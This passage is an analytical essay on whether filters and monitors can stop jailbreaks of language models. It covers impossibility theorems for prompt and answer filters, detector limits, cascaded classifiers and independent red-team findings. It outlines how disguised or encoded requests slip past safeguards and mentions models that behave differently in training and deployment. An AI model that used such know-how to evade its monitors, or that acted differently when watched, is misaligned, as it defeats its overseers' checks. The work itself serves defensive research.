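The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that takes at least a set amount of computation to read, even with many computers working in parallel. In the theorem, the model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't.

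Ball and colleagues prove four related results under other assumptions. "Polynomial time" in the table means, roughly, any practical amount of computation.

| Type of filter | Limit on the filter's computation | Main additional assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks prompts | Much less than the model's | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Blocks prompts | Polynomial time | The model and the attacker share a secret key |
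| Blocks prompts | Polynomial time | The attacker uses a public key that belongs to the model |
| Blocks answers | Polynomial time, even if more than the model's | Time-lock puzzles exist, and neither the model nor the filter can check directly whether an answer is harmful |
| Rewrites prompts | Efficient, using only certain edits | A hidden watermark can survive those edits |

Each of these theorems shows that filtering fails for at least one possible model. That rules out a defense that works on every possible model, but it doesn't show that filtering fails on Llama or Claude. Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, and two of the results require a model that cooperates with the attacker.

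They argue that such models are relevant because contrived weaknesses in cryptography have sometimes turned into real ones. In 2016, for example, an attacker used a flaw that people had considered theoretical to steal more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. They also cite evidence that some language models behave differently in training and in deployment. These are good reasons to take worst cases seriously, but neither shows that an ordinary chatbot resembles the models in the proofs.

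The theorem about answers is also limited because its proof constructs a definition of harm to go with the model. Ball and colleagues note that a filter for answers is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a harder case is a complex business plan that would cut costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. Step-by-step instructions for making a weapon are usually easier to recognise as harmful, at least if they aren't encoded.

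The result about rewriting is relevant to MirrorShield, which asks the model to simplify a flagged prompt. The theorem covers only edits that leave the hidden watermark intact. More drastic rewriting might remove what an attacker has hidden, but it could also change the meaning of an honest user's prompt.

### Is it easier to detect tampering?

MirrorShield is designed to detect prompts that affect the model in unusual ways. This might seem easier than identifying the request in a disguised prompt.

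Researchers in image recognition had a similar hope for defending against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. Because correct labelling was difficult, many of them instead built detectors, which can reject an image as suspicious without labelling it. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that if a detector can handle every alteration up to some distance ε, it is possible to build a classifier that labels images correctly after any alteration up to ε/2, with an error rate no higher than the detector's, and that the reverse is also true.

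Suppose a detector may reject a picture of a cat that has been altered by up to 4 units, but never gives it a wrong label. An attacker alters the picture by 2 units. The new classifier searches all the images within 2 units of the altered one until it finds an image that the detector accepts. The search must succeed because the original picture is one of those images. Every image in the search is also within 4 units of the original, so if the detector accepts one, it must label it "cat".

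The search would be far too slow to be practical. But the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr cites evidence that data limits robust classifiers more than computing power does. So a very good detector would imply a surprisingly good classifier.

Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. In one case, the implied classifier would have been right on 75% of altered images, compared with 30% for the best real one. The main reason was that most researchers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not attackers who adapted to the detectors. Other researchers later broke many of the detectors.

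Results with mathematical guarantees agreed much better with the theorem. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for alterations up to a certain size, and one detector had 37% for alterations twice as large, which is close to what the theorem predicts.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to jailbreaks, because it assumes a consistent measure of distance and a limit on how far the attacker can change the input. A jailbreak can be any text of any length, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between a plain request and a role-play version of it. Tramèr's check is still a reason to treat a claim that an entropy score can detect every disguise with as much scrutiny as a claim that a classifier can correctly classify every disguised request, especially if nobody has tested the score against an adaptive attacker.

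### Identical prompts from different people

Dual-use questions remain a problem even when nothing is disguised and the defense has unlimited computing power. Suppose 1,000 people send the same question about a dangerous chemical, and 5% of them intend to harm someone. A rule based only on the text must either allow the question, which helps the 50 people who mean harm, or block it, which refuses the 950 who don't.

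Refusing at random doesn't avoid the problem, because a defense that refuses half the time will help about 25 people who mean harm and refuse about 475 who don't. Blocking the question does less damage than answering it only if helping one person who means harm is more than 19 times as bad as refusing one person who doesn't.

Entropy can't change these numbers, because of a result in information theory called the data-processing inequality:

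I(intent; score) ≤ I(intent; prompt)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. By the inequality, a score computed from a prompt can't contain more information about the sender's intent than the prompt does. In the example, uncertainty about a sender's intent is about 0.199 nats, and reading the question doesn't reduce it because everyone sends the same text. MirrorShield's ratio can't reduce it either, since the mirrors, the attention weights and the ratio all come from the same prompt and model.

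An entropy score could still help to reveal the request in a prompt, because the inequality concerns how much information is present, not how easy it is to use. An encoded prompt contains the harmful request even if a simple filter can't detect it, and the chatbot's internal computation may make the request easier to detect.

Whether this counts against a universal defense depends on the defense's purpose. A defense meant to enforce a written policy about which questions the model should answer can work perfectly while treating all 1,000 people alike. But one meant to stop anyone with bad intentions from getting help needs information about the person asking. The access controls that Glukhov and colleagues recommend depend on that information.

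### Signals from inside the model

Supporters of entropy-guided defenses can answer the results about weak filters by pointing out that MirrorShield and TERM read attention weights from the chatbot itself, so they don't have to reproduce its computation with a smaller model.

The theorems do not rule out a defense that reads the chatbot's attention weights. Ball and colleagues draw their conclusion about filters external to the model's architecture and weights, and their main theorem applies only to filters much faster than the model. A defense that reads attention weights benefits from all the computation the chatbot has done so far. Glukhov and colleagues also exclude methods that use a model's internal representations from their results.

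But a defense can still measure the signal too early. MirrorShield scores a prompt before the model begins to answer, so it could miss a disguised request that a model reasoning step by step might decode only after writing several paragraphs. TERM and Anthropic's linear probe keep monitoring the model as it writes, so they are better able to catch such a request.

The theorems also don't show that an internal signal will work. Attention entropy reduces a large set of attention weights to a few numbers, which loses most of the detail. A model's activations might contain clear evidence of a harmful request while its attention entropy looks normal. Glukhov and colleagues doubt that anyone could guarantee the reliability of a detector based on internal representations. The reply therefore makes a good case for looking inside the model, but a weaker one for measuring entropy.

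### Combining several checks

If no single check is enough, a developer can use several. The way they are combined determines which errors they reduce. Suppose check A misses 5% of attacks and flags 5% of benign prompts, while check B misses 10% of attacks and flags 1% of benign prompts. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Arrangement | Attacks missed | Benign prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
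| A alone | 5% | 5% |
| B alone | 10% | 1% |
| Block if either check flags the prompt | 0.5% | 5.95% |
| Block only if both checks flag the prompt | 14.5% | 0.05% |

If either check can block a prompt, an attacker has to get past both. This greatly reduces missed attacks but blocks more benign prompts. The last row describes a simple cascade, in which A checks every prompt and sends the suspicious ones to B for a final decision. This saves computation and nearly eliminates false alarms, but an attacker has to get past only one of the two checks. The first check must therefore flag nearly every attack, even if it also flags many benign prompts.

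The latest version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers is a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe as the first check, which passed on about 5.5% of real traffic to the second. The second check is a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The final score combines both:

score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

A positive value from either check suggests the exchange is harmful, and a negative value suggests it is harmless. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 0.65. A strongly positive value from the probe can therefore outweigh a mildly negative one from the classifier, which can't happen in the simple cascade.

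Combining the probe with the classifier works because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than a pair of classifiers that used more compute. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this comparison on the same exchanges they used to measure performance, which would make the result look slightly better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well.

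They compared four systems, with computation measured relative to the first:

| System | Computation | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Smaller classifier, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
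| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in computation. The final system needs about a fortieth as much as the single classifier and an eighth as much as the earlier cascade, although it refuses slightly more traffic than either.

The improvement in security is less certain. The final system's rate is based on one vulnerability, which attackers found in an estimated 1,736 hours. At the earlier cascade's rate, they would have found about 1.7 in the same number of attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time even at the oldest system's rate. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the bounty payments and questions between some of the tests.

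The reported absence of universal jailbreaks against the final system also depends on a strict definition, which requires detailed answers to all eight target questions. The one serious vulnerability covered more than five of them, a majority, so it seems to meet Cunningham and colleagues' general definition of a universal jailbreak.

Cunningham and colleagues didn't test whether adding an entropy score would help. Using entropy as the only first check would be risky, because a plainly worded harmful request with normal entropy would never reach the classifier. Adding the entropy score to the probe and classifier scores would avoid this problem, but it would help only if it caught attacks that the other two missed.

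### Results from independent testers

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced AI systems. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It defines these as techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful request categories, a broader definition than Anthropic's.

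The Institute needed about 40 times as much expert time to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. Davies says the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. But the improvement was uneven, and Davies reports that breaking safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Concentrating a defense on the most dangerous subjects may be a sensible use of resources, but it doesn't protect equally against all harms.

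More capable models weren't necessarily harder to jailbreak. Davies found that general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK's AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort and money companies put into their defenses.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Additional checks, such as a separate classifier or an entropy monitor, offer little protection for these models because whoever runs the model can leave the checks out.

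In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that could generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automated tools had also helped experts break Anthropic's intermediate system, so tests that use only prompts written by people may overestimate a system's security.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI measured the security of four leading models by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get their help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack it tried, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. The costs differed by more than a factor of 100 across the four models. A cost of $14,000 is enough to deter many casual attackers,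 but someone with a larger budget or a new method might still break the two strongest models.
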